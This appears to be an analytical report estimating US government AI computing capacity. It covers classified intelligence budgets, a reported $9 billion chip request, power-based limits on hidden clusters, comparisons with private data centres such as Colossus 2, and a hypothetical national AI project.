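Rubin makes the problem worse, because Nvidia designed it mainly for short numbers. It is worth 8.8 H100s at 8 bits, 4.0 at 16 bits and only 0.5 at 64 bits. For work at 16 bits, the central case would fall from 1.14 million H100-equivalents to 0.53 million. At that precision and Morgan Stanley's prices, a Rubin rack gives slightly less computing per dollar than a GB300 rack. Epoch AI uses 8 bits because it believes most of the largest training runs now do, but an agency with older software might not see the full benefit. Nvidia's most prominent figure for Rubin, 50,000 trillion operations per second,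 is for 4-bit work and includes operations on zeros that the chip skips. Comparing it with the H100's 8-bit speed would make each Rubin chip appear to be worth 25 H100s.

The last common error is to apply today's price to chips that arrive years later. Dividing the central case's $17.7 billion by the 2024 price of an H100 gives 630,000 H100s. That is almost five times too many chips, but only a little over half of the central estimate in H100-equivalents. Newer chips cost more and provide much more computing, so using an old price overstates the number of chips and understates the computing capacity. When an agency will spend the money over several years, it is safer to split the total by expected delivery year and use a separate chip and price for each.

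## Estimating what classified budgets hide

Estimating chip purchases requires a spending figure, but the government publishes very few for secret programmes. It publishes two annual totals for intelligence and the size of some classified budget lines, and journalists have reported one large secret request for AI chips. An estimator can combine these with physical evidence, such as construction projects and electricity use, to judge how much hidden computing is plausible.

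### The two intelligence totals

The National Intelligence Program (NIP) pays for intelligence work that serves the whole government, including most of the work of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) pays for intelligence that mainly serves military commanders.

| Fiscal year | Stage | NIP | MIP | Total |
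|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Appropriation | $65.7 billion | $24.1 billion | $89.8 billion |
| 2023 | Appropriation | $71.7 billion | $27.9 billion | $99.6 billion |
| 2024 | Appropriation | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion | $106.3 billion |
| 2025 | Appropriation | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 2026 | Request | $81.9 billion | $33.6 billion | $115.5 billion |
| 2027 | Request | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

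The amounts up to 2025 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data*, and the 2026 requests come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The two 2027 requests are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's (ODNI) *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. ODNI coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies.

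A 2007 law requires ODNI to publish the NIP appropriation within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, so the 2026 figure was due by 30 October 2026. An estimator should use that figure in place of the request. The Pentagon publishes the MIP total voluntarily. Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the latest total, which is 8 percent below the request.

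The MIP request for 2027 is $16.4 billion higher than the one for 2026. Nobody outside the government can tell how much of the increase, if any, is for AI, because the Pentagon releases only the total. Other programs could also explain it. For example, the Pentagon's reconciliation request includes $7.7 billion for satellites that track aircraft, and some of that may count as military intelligence.

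Most intelligence money is inside the defence budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes its defence bill as funding both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Adding the intelligence totals to the defence total would therefore count most of the intelligence money twice.

The totals also do not show how much each agency gets. The best public breakdown is a summary that Edward Snowden leaked to the *Washington Post* in 2013, which listed $10.8 billion for the NSA out of a $52.6 billion request, or about a fifth. If the NSA still had a fifth of the NIP in 2025, its budget would have been about $15 billion, most of which would have gone to staff, listening equipment and ordinary computing.

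### Secret lines and money that passes through

The Pentagon's summary tables often combine the secret programmes in an account into one line called "Classified Programs", so the total is public but not what it funds. Other lines have a name but almost no description, such as the $2.4 billion reconciliation request for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The Department of War says only that the money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and that the details are classified.

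If the entire $2.4 billion went to a data centre, it would buy about 10,600 of Nvidia's Rubin chips under the central assumptions used earlier for the AI Arsenal, and they would need 34 megawatts of power. But "deterrence" could equally refer to cyber weapons, drones or software, which might include very little computing, so the only defensible range is zero to about 10,600 chips.

One agency's budget can also include money that another agency spends. The best-known case is the Air Force, whose budget in the mid-2020s included roughly $40 billion to $45 billion a year of "pass-through" money that it does not control, much of which is thought to go to intelligence agencies. Dividing the Air Force's classified spending by the price of a chip would therefore count other agencies' satellites and salaries as Air Force computing. Pass-through money probably also overlaps heavily with the NIP, so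 adding it to the intelligence totals would count much of the same money twice.

Even Congress has trouble tracking intelligence spending. The House Intelligence Committee's bill says agencies leave a "significant" amount of intelligence funding out of the budget documents they send to Congress, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Only one intelligence agency has ever had a clean audit. Outsiders may soon see even less, because a Senate bill would require the government to obligate and spend National Intelligence Program money through secure systems.

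### The $9 billion request for AI chips

In late May 2026, the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed current and former officials, that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for the intelligence agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried the article, as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. The officials said the request was partly for data centres that could support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was "reprogramming" another $800 million to get computing capacity sooner.

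The White House declined to discuss the chip shortage or its response. Its spokesman complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not specifically deny the $9 billion. The CIA, the NSA and ODNI declined to comment.

Later accounts added details that the original article does not support. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* reported that the $800 million came "from other government budgets" and that the $9 billion would pay for "federal data centres". The original article does not say where the $800 million came from, and in budget law "reprogramming" means moving money within an account, so the money may have stayed within the intelligence agencies. According to the article, Amazon and other cloud companies are also expected to build the data centres, in which case the government would be renting them.

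At the prices used below, $9 billion would buy about 65,000 GB300 chips and the secure buildings to house them. At the retail rental price of $5.00 an hour per chip, the same amount would rent about 51,000 chips for four years, and the $800 million could rent about 18,000 for one year.

There is no public evidence that Congress has provided the money. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its annual bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May, days before the article appeared, although its members may already have known about the request. According to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the amounts are in a classified schedule. In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that its version was "significantly increasing funding" for access to the most advanced AI models, but gave no amount. That funding could pay for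 chips or for subscriptions to company services.

Both bills only authorize spending. The money would probably come through the secret part of the defence appropriations bill, which Congress had not finished by early December.

### Does the $9 billion overlap with other requests?

The request could be part of one of the published totals or separate from all of them.

| Possible location | For | Against |
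|---|---|---|
| NIP request, $81.9 billion | It pays for the CIA and most of the NSA | The total did not rise from 2026, so other programmes would have had to shrink by about 11 percent |
| MIP request, $50.0 billion | It rose by $16.4 billion | It does not normally pay for the CIA |
| Pentagon's $46 billion AI request | The Pentagon describes it as "Joint and Interagency", and the buildings would be suitable for secret intelligence work | The *Times* does not connect the two |
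| A separate request | The *Times* calls the money "additional" | No public document shows one |

The $9 billion seems most likely to be a separate request, because the *Times* describes it as new money and ODNI had published its $81.9 billion NIP figure a month earlier. But the Senate committee still gave that figure in August, so any addition either was outside that total or had not led to a new public figure. Until there is better evidence, an estimator should put the combined total of the two AI requests at $46 billion to $55 billion.

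### What the shortage implies about existing computers

The same article provides some of the best evidence of how much modern AI hardware the intelligence agencies already had. Officials said that the shortage had made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, which required Grace Blackwell chips. The agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for suitable buildings.

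A rack of 72 GB300 chips costs about $5.7 million installed, so agencies that together receive about $100 billion a year could easily pay for a few. A few racks would normally be enough to test a new model. If the agencies could not easily test one, they probably had very few such racks on the networks where they needed them. The bottleneck was probably secure space with enough power and cooling rather than money.

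The agencies did have older chips, and Anthropic's Mythos model could run on the previous generation. That is one reason the White House let the NSA keep using Mythos after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August, Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was still using the model experimentally. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a recently departed official as saying that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". An agency with a large secret cluster and its own comparable model would have had less reason to make an exception for Anthropic.

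This argument warrants caution, partly because officials who want $9 billion benefit from stories about a shortage. The shortage mainly concerned classified cloud networks, most of which Amazon runs, and the NSA also has its own data centres. A very secret programme might have chips that the officials who spoke to the *Times* did not know about, or could not use for ordinary work. The article therefore makes a large hidden cluster of Blackwell chips unlikely as of May 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about older chips.

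### What construction records revealed in Utah

The NSA's data centre at Camp Williams, near Bluffdale in Utah, shows how much a secret agency may have to disclose when it builds. The Pentagon's public construction budgets listed the project by location, with funding instalments over several years, and the Army Corps of Engineers managed the work. Construction cost about $1.5 billion, and the site opened around 2014 with a planned power supply of 65 megawatts. Local journalists later obtained records of its water use from the city.

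These records revealed the building years before it opened, but not the computers inside, which were paid for from the classified budget. Public guesses about how much data the site could store differed by a factor of thousands, even though they all used the same floor area and power supply.

The Utah site cost about $23 million per megawatt to build, or roughly $32 million in today's money. An ordinary data centre now costs about $10.5 million per megawatt of site power. Some of the difference is for offices and other facilities, and the Utah site was designed for equipment that used less power per square metre. Still, a threefold difference suggests that the 50 percent premium for secure construction used in the AI Arsenal estimate may be too low.

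A new cluster doesn't always need a new building. If the NSA replaced everything at its Utah site with GB300s, the site's 65 megawatts would support about 27,000 of them. The agency would have to install liquid cooling, but the work could look like routine maintenance and might never appear as a construction project.

### How large could a hidden cluster be?

Suppose an intelligence agency secretly bought GB300 chips and put them all in one new building. On the earlier figures, each chip costs $79,000 installed and needs 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, and its share of a building with the 50 percent security premium adds about $38,000. If storage, software and management take 15 percent of the whole budget, the full cost is:

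($79,000 + $38,000) ÷ 0.85 = about $137,000 per chip

**Power.** A large military base can use tens of megawatts, so an extra 30 might not stand out. At 100 megawatts, the utility usually has to plan new substations or transmission lines, which often leads to public filings, and the cooling equipment should be visible in satellite images. These are the same kinds of evidence that Epoch AI uses to find private data centres. Cooling and other overhead add 14 percent to IT power, so 100 megawatts would support:

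100,000 kW ÷ 1.14 ÷ 2.1 kW = about 42,000 chips

The agency could generate its own electricity and avoid the utility, but gas turbines and pipelines are also hard to hide.

**Construction.** A building for 42,000 chips would cost about $1.6 billion with the 50 percent premium, slightly more than the Utah data centre cost before adjusting for inflation. The Pentagon sometimes lists construction at a "classified location", so the budget could show the project's cost but not its location. An estimator should add up such entries each year and treat them as possible data centres. House appropriators have demanded scrutiny of data centres on military bases, which could also create public records.

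The 42,000 chips would cost about $5.7 billion, or 5.6 percent of the total intelligence budget for 2025, an amount the agencies could hide. A much looser upper limit comes from assuming that all spending above the 2022 level went to the cluster. That extra spending was $9.8 billion in 2023, $16.5 billion in 2024 and $11.3 billion in 2025, a total of $37.6 billion, which is enough for about 274,000 chips. Inflation and satellites must have taken a large part of it.

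**Chips.** Nvidia sold about four million chips of its Hopper generation, so 42,000 would be about 1 percent of a comparable production run. A cloud company or server maker could buy them without naming the final customer. An order of 200,000 would be harder to hide from supply-chain analysts, particularly during a shortage. The government is very unlikely to have made its own chips in secret, since Intel had received only about $200 million from the Secure Enclave programme by March 2026.

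| Evidence | Assumed point at which the cluster should show | Chips | Site power | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, on an existing base | 30 megawatts; below this it might not stand out | 12,500 | 30 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Power, at a new site | 100 megawatts | 42,000 | 100 MW | $5.7 billion |
| Chip supply | 5 percent of four million chips | 200,000 | 480 MW | $27 billion |
| Intelligence totals | All growth since 2022 | 274,000 | 655 MW | $37.6 billion |

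Power gives the tightest limit. Assuming a single hidden site draws at most 100 megawatts, it probably has fewer than 42,000 GB300s, or about 105,000 H100-equivalents. The 100-megawatt figure is a judgement, and doubling it would double the chip limit.

The limit also rises with each new generation of chips. The same site could support about 27,000 Rubin chips, equivalent to 240,000 H100s. If the agencies had only Hopper chips, as the reported shortage suggests, the limit would be about 72,000 H100-equivalents.

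The lower bound is much weaker. Some classified AI computing certainly exists, since the agencies already run models on secret networks, but the publicly documented minimum is close to zero chips, excluding machines that the government has announced. One announced machine, El Capitan, does classified work on more than 44,000 accelerators, and its size and power are public.

Small purchases can be easier to find than large secret ones. The FBI, part of which belongs to the intelligence community, plans to spend up to $88 million on AI servers and other hardware, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Plans $88M AI Infrastructure Investment* (2026). That is about 1 percent of the reported $9 billion request. The FBI did not keep this purchase secret, so it does not show that every purchase above $88 million would become public.

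The evidence behind these bounds varies in quality:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The intelligence agencies received $101.1 billion in 2025 | Documented in official releases |
| The Pentagon requested $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence | Documented, without details |
| The White House approved a $9 billion request and redirected $800 million | Unnamed officials, through the *Times* |
| A lack of chips hampered the CIA and the NSA | Unnamed officials, through the *Times* |
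| The agencies had few Grace Blackwell racks in May 2026 | Inferred from the reported shortage |
| One hidden site has fewer than 42,000 GB300s | Inferred from assumed costs and an assumed power threshold |

### Dispersed sites

An agency could avoid the power test by dividing its chips among several bases. Ten sites of 30 megawatts each would have about 125,000 GB300s in total, three times the limit for one site. None of the sites would necessarily attract attention.

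Money then becomes the tighter limit. The ten sites would cost about $17 billion, while 5 percent of the agencies' budgets from 2023 to 2025 would have provided $15 billion for hidden AI clusters, enough for about 112,000 chips. The 5 percent is a guess, chosen between the 0.8 percent of the 2025 total that the administration reportedly redirected ($800 million) and the 9 percent it reportedly requested ($9 billion). Agencies that could find $15 billion without anyone noticing would probably not have needed a special request for $9 billion.

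Dispersed chips are also less useful for training a large model, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data over long distances. Dispersal matters much less for running finished models, since each site can answer requests separately. For example, each site could analyse a different batch of intercepted messages.

### Rented and borrowed computers

Renting weakens the argument further, because outsiders may find a cloud company's data centre without learning who uses it. Five percent of the 2025 intelligence total would rent about 115,000 GB300s for a year at $5.00 an hour each, though secure capacity would cost more. An estimate based only on government buildings would miss all of this rented capacity.

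Construction time also limits how much computing classified budgets can hide. The *Times* reported that it would take companies a long time to build data centres with Grace Blackwells for the secret cloud networks, even if Congress approved the money at once. Cloud companies' public statements about new government capacity therefore help set an upper limit. Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts would exceed anything the power test allows at a single hidden site, but Amazon only expected to start building it in 2026.

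An agency can also send its work to an AI company's computers, in which case it might pay for each request and never have an identifiable set of chips. ExecutiveGov lists a company-hosted service as one way the NSA could get access to advanced models, along with running them inside government-controlled systems. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memo told the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies.

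In an emergency, the government might get far more computing. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has let presidents require companies to put defence orders ahead of other customers'. It is less clear how far the Act would apply to computing time that another customer had already bought, but many companies would probably cooperate voluntarily. The upper limit would then depend on how much private computing exists, and the intelligence budget would be almost no help in estimating that.

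Borrowed computers would not suit every task, because working on unclassified networks could expose secrets, former intelligence officials told the *Times*. An agency could more safely use a private cluster to train a model on public data, or to search for flaws in widely used software, and then move the results to its own network. The bounds above apply only to computers that the government owns or rents in normal times, so an estimator should list this emergency capacity separately.

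## Comparing government computing with the largest private companies

The Energy Department's El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora rank second, third and fourth in the world on the Top500 list of scientific supercomputers. Yet Colossus 2, a private data centre in Memphis, has more than ten times their combined capacity for AI work. The list ranks machines by 64-bit speed, and owners enter them voluntarily, so most large AI data centres are missing from it. The top ten in the June 2026 edition included only one machine from a big cloud company, Microsoft's Eagle in seventh place (TOP500, 2026). 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the November edition had only 27 new systems, the fewest on record, and that the organisers said growth had moved to "AI factories".

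A fair comparison uses the same precision and compares yearly spending with yearly spending, or installed capacity with installed capacity, at the same date and stage of completion. For example, the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure is larger than the cost of Colossus 2, which was about $35.8 billion according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). But Congress has not provided any of the requested money, while Colossus 2 was already running in August 2026.

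Private sites grow so fast that the comparison depends on the date of the figures. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a year-old figure would be too low by a factor of about three.

### Laboratories and the companies that own their chips

OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on a few large companies for their computing, according to Epoch AI. Adding Anthropic's capacity to Amazon's would therefore count many of the same machines twice. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two-thirds of the world's AI computing, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024.

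Epoch AI's data on AI chips tracks only who owns them, because ownership is easier to trace than use. But a site can have several users. For example, SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them. Epoch AI judges that the leading laboratories probably use less than half of all AI computing, so the cloud companies' totals are also a poor guide to how much computing any one laboratory has.

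Ownership is the more practical basis for comparing companies with the government, because neither the agencies nor the laboratories publish the hours they rent.

### Spending in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta planned a combined $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table compares the government's main computing lines with the top of that range.

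| Spender | Amount | Share of $740 billion | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 30% | Plan, partly spent |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 28% | Plan, partly spent |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 23% | Plan, partly spent |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 20% | Plan, partly spent |
| Energy Department, three civilian computing centres | $0.67 billion | 0.09% | Appropriation, fiscal 2026 |
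| Energy Department, all of ASCR | $1.12 billion | 0.15% | Appropriation, fiscal 2026 |
| Energy Department, nuclear weapons computing | $0.8–0.9 billion | 0.1% | Approximate yearly funding, mid-2020s |
| Pentagon, AI infrastructure | $46 billion | 6% | Request, fiscal 2027 |

ASCR, the Energy Department's civilian computing programme, already includes the three centres. ASCR and nuclear weapons computing together receive about $2 billion a year, roughly what the four companies planned to spend in a day. Much of the $2 billion goes to scientists and software.

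The 6 percent figure overstates the Pentagon's share for two reasons. First, the request is for fiscal 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in calendar 2027, which would reduce the share to 4.6 percent. Second, the request includes $12.3 billion of operating money, which may go to rent and services. Without it, the two procurement lines total $33.7 billion, or 3.4 percent of $1 trillion.

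The government's fiscal year starts three months before the calendar year, but this makes little difference to the comparison. The companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Their third-quarter spending was 84 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If they spent at least that much in the fourth quarter of 2025, their total for fiscal 2026 was $630 billion or more. Using $630 billion instead of $740 billion would raise ASCR's share from 0.15 to 0.18 percent.

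A bigger problem is that company totals include assets unrelated to AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, went to its cloud business and the rest to things such as warehouses and delivery. Even the cloud spending covers buildings and ordinary servers as well as accelerators. Alphabet reported that about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking, and 35 percent to data centres.

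These two percentages allow a rough correction to the four-company total. Counting only the cloud share of Amazon's plan reduces it to about $663 billion. If all four companies divided their money as Alphabet did, about $430 billion of that would pay for servers and networking. If only half of this equipment spending were for AI, it would come to about $215 billion, still more than 300 times the 2026 budget of the three civilian centres.

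The totals also leave out some private AI capacity. Meta plans to lease data centres in Louisiana and Texas once they are finished. The projects are expected to cost $41 billion, but Meta owns 20 percent of them, so its own investment would be about $8 billion. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, planned up to $88 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Adding that amount gives the $828 billion reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

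Comparing spending probably overstates the government's disadvantage in hardware, because the Energy Department has paid less for each unit of capacity. El Capitan cost $600 million and provides about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or $13,600 each. Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, and buildings and power supply explain only part of the difference. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that public projects often get larger discounts.

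### The largest machines

As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon built it for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 was the largest in September, with an estimated 946 megawatts, and is now second.

| Site | Owner | Stage | Power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
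| New Carlisle | Amazon | Operating | 1,037 MW | – |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Operating | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | Operating | 824 MW | About 970,000 |
| Aurora | Energy Department | Operating | 39 MW | About 54,000 |
| El Capitan | Energy Department | Operating | 30 MW | About 44,000 |
| Frontier | Energy Department | Operating | 25 MW | About 7,000 |
| Lux | Unclear | Operating | – | Up to about 17,000 |
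| Equinox | Unclear | Planned for 2026 | About 21 MW | About 25,000 |
| Solstice | Unclear | Announced, no date | About 210 MW | About 250,000 |
| Colossus 2, expanded | SpaceXAI | Planned for early 2027 | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | Planned for 2028 | 2,263 MW | – |
| AI Arsenal | Pentagon | Request | About 416 MW | About 1,140,000 |

Epoch AI estimated the power of the private sites and the capacity of Colossus 2. The Abilene figure assumes the same computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2. New Carlisle would need a different ratio because it uses Amazon's own chips, and the chips for Fairwater may still change. The capacities of the government's operating machines are based on the chip makers' peak 8-bit speeds. The table's figures for Equinox and Solstice assume chips like the GB300, and its figure for the AI Arsenal is the central estimate of how much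 computing $29.5 billion could buy.

Together, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora drew 93 megawatts in benchmark tests and have a computing capacity of about 105,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about ten times the power and nearly eleven times the capacity. The power figures are not quite comparable, because the government's show measured use and Epoch AI's show the most a site can draw. The difference is small, though, as El Capitan's peak of 34.8 megawatts is 17 percent above its benchmark figure.

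About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates for private sites fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At the low end of that range, Colossus 2 would have 676 megawatts, still seven times as much as the three government machines combined. The estimates for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 differ by only 10 percent, so it is uncertain which site is larger.

Frontier would be worth about 15,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, twice as many as in the table, because an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 and Frontier's chips are not any faster. Aurora ranks ahead of El Capitan on Intel's advertised speeds, but Pilz and colleagues rank El Capitan as the largest public AI supercomputer.

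Lux, the first new machine of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, was running by November 2026 (Amir 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It entered the Top500 at number 14 (Roach 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The machine at number 12 reached 342.6 petaflops, so Lux must be slower. If Lux's MI355X chips reached 64 percent of their peak speed in the Top500 test, as El Capitan's did, it used fewer than 7,000 of them, or about 17,000 H100-equivalents at most. The full machine could be larger if the laboratory tested only part of it.

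The government's planned machines would not close the gap. Solstice would have less than a quarter of the capacity that Colossus 2 has now. The AI Arsenal would roughly match today's Colossus 2, but only if Congress funded it, and the Pentagon is very unlikely to have it running before 2028. Microsoft expects to finish Fairwater by then. If Fairwater were filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips, the same chips assumed for the AI Arsenal, it would have about 6 million H100-equivalents.

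### The study of public and private ownership

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that entered service between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system needed chips suited to AI on a single campus and at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. They searched company announcements, the Top500 list and records of notable AI models, then classified each owner as a company, a public body (including universities) or a mixture of the two.

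Companies' share of the computing capacity in the sample rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. Oak Ridge's Summit was the leading system in 2019, with 27,648 accelerators. By March 2025 the leader was the original Colossus, with 200,000 accelerators and over 50 times Summit's performance.

The performance of the leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year during this period, compared with 2.7 for the leading company systems. In March 2025, El Capitan had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus. It now has about 4 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

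The sample covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues still consider the shift towards companies robust, because it was large and appeared across the whole sample. They also think they found government machines much more easily than private ones, because governments publish more about their projects. The true public share was therefore probably below 15 percent.

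The public share of the world total is below 15 percent, but how far below depends on how many public machines the sample missed. Public bodies own 15 percent of the capacity in the sample. If the sample included every public machine and covered 15 percent of all capacity, public bodies would own 15 percent of 15 percent, or just over 2 percent of the world total. The true share is somewhere between 2 and 15 percent. "Public" here includes universities and foreign governments as well as US agencies.

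In December 2026, the stored copy of Epoch AI's page on ownership by sector still listed the company share as 80 percent, so there is no newer public-private split. The best later evidence covers individual owners. 翁 reports an Epoch AI estimate that five large US cloud companies held 71 percent of AI computing at the end of 2025, somewhat above the two-thirds in Epoch AI's own summary.

Epoch AI also estimates a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The operating federal machines in the table add up to at most 122,000, or about 0.8 percent of that. Adding a hidden government site at the upper limit worked out earlier, about 105,000 H100-equivalents, would raise the share to only 1.5 percent. Private capacity has grown since the estimate, so the federal share is probably lower today.

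### Whether the gap matters

The US government owns far less AI computing than the largest companies, and the gap has been widening. It may also need far less, because cloud companies buy chips to serve other businesses and hundreds of millions of users, which no agency has to do.

Scientific work also depends less on the kind of computing companies buy. If every chip in Colossus 2 were a B200, the site would have less than three times the combined 64-bit speed of El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. Some of its chips are B300s, which have very little 64-bit capacity, so the actual advantage is smaller. For long climate or weapons simulations at 64-bit precision, the government's machines are still among the best in the world.

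Government users want more computing than they have, judging by the oversubscribed machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge and the reported chip shortage at the intelligence agencies. Researchers do not pay for the time they request, so their requests may overstate the need. Still, agencies could probably use several times their present capacity, even if they could not use a hundred times as much.

The answer also depends on whether the government wants to train its own leading AI models. Grok 3, the largest known training run as of mid-2025, took about 4 × 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of its peak 8-bit speed, El Capitan would need about 130 days for that:

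4 × 10^26 ÷ (44,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4) = about 11.5 million seconds

Colossus 2 would need about five days. So a government laboratory could train a model on the scale of the largest in 2025 if it stopped most of its weapons simulations for four months. But it could not keep up with companies that run many experiments before each large training run.

The government can also rent computing power. Pilz and colleagues note that public bodies can use many private machines through cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic have built leading models mainly on other companies' computers, which is good evidence that an organisation can do advanced AI work without owning a large cluster.

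Matching El Capitan's AI capacity with rented chips would take about 17,600 GB300s. At the retail price of $5.00 an hour each, they would cost $770 million a year, which is more than the laboratory paid for the whole machine. An agency with steady work for ten thousand chips would probably do better to own them, while one with occasional large jobs would do better to rent.

Renting is harder for secret work because cloud companies will want multi-year commitments before they build separate data centres for it, and an agency that relies on one-year operating money may struggle to make those commitments. Even large customers have to wait for capacity, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries".

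The third reply is that the government could direct private computing to its own work in an emergency, perhaps under the Defense Production Act. Its potential capacity is therefore much larger than what it has now.

### How large a national project could become

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what could result from a national project, started by the government, that combined private AI computing. They assumed spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, which at their peaks cost 0.4 percent and 0.8 percent of US economic output a year. The same shares of today's output would be about $122 billion and $244 billion.

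Their first calculation assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years. It also assumes that 80 percent of the money goes to hardware and that computing per dollar improves by 30 percent a year. A 100-day training run on that hardware, at 40 percent of its peak 8-bit speed, would perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

The second calculation starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho added the AI hardware already in the United States, worth about $99 billion, to projected purchases of about $230 billion a year. The total was about 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Their headline estimate is a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

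The assumption about money now looks modest. Four companies planned to spend $740 billion in 2026, about three times the Apollo figure, although some of that is unrelated to AI. A national project would therefore depend less on raising new money than on gaining control of what companies are already buying. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing.

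The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts of electrical power for all 27 million H100-equivalents looks too low. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, that many would need about 23 gigawatts of IT power, and even Rubin chips would need almost 10. Part of the difference may come from the assumption of 40 percent utilisation. If power use was reduced in the same proportion, the reduction was probably too large, because a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of electricity.

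Berg and Ho considered a single site, and power was the main physical obstacle they examined. They expected new gas plants to supply the project, since developers planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. That would meet a demand of 7.4 gigawatts but not 23. A project that used existing data centres would avoid much of the power problem, but it would have to divide its training across many sites.

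| Capacity | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operating federal machines in the earlier table | About 0.12 million | The government can use it now |
| AI Arsenal | About 1.1 million | Depends on Congress |
| Five large US cloud companies, end of 2025 | About 11 million | Companies own it and customers already use it |
| National project, end of 2027 | About 27 million | Hypothetical |

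The rows overlap, so they should not be added together. A national project would absorb much of the cloud companies' capacity, and the AI Arsenal would compete with those companies for the same chips.

Berg and Ho assumed that such a project would have ample money and political support, and they did not predict that it would happen. They also pointed out that a war over Taiwan, which might lead the government to start such a project, could cut off the supply of new chips. The project would then have to rely mostly on chips already in the country, all taken from existing customers.

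More chips would not remove every delay either, because engineers have to test a new method at increasing scales before using it in the largest run, and some of those tests must run in sequence. In July 2025, Berg and Ho allowed two and a half years for the whole effort. A project that started in December 2026 would have only 13 months to meet the same date.
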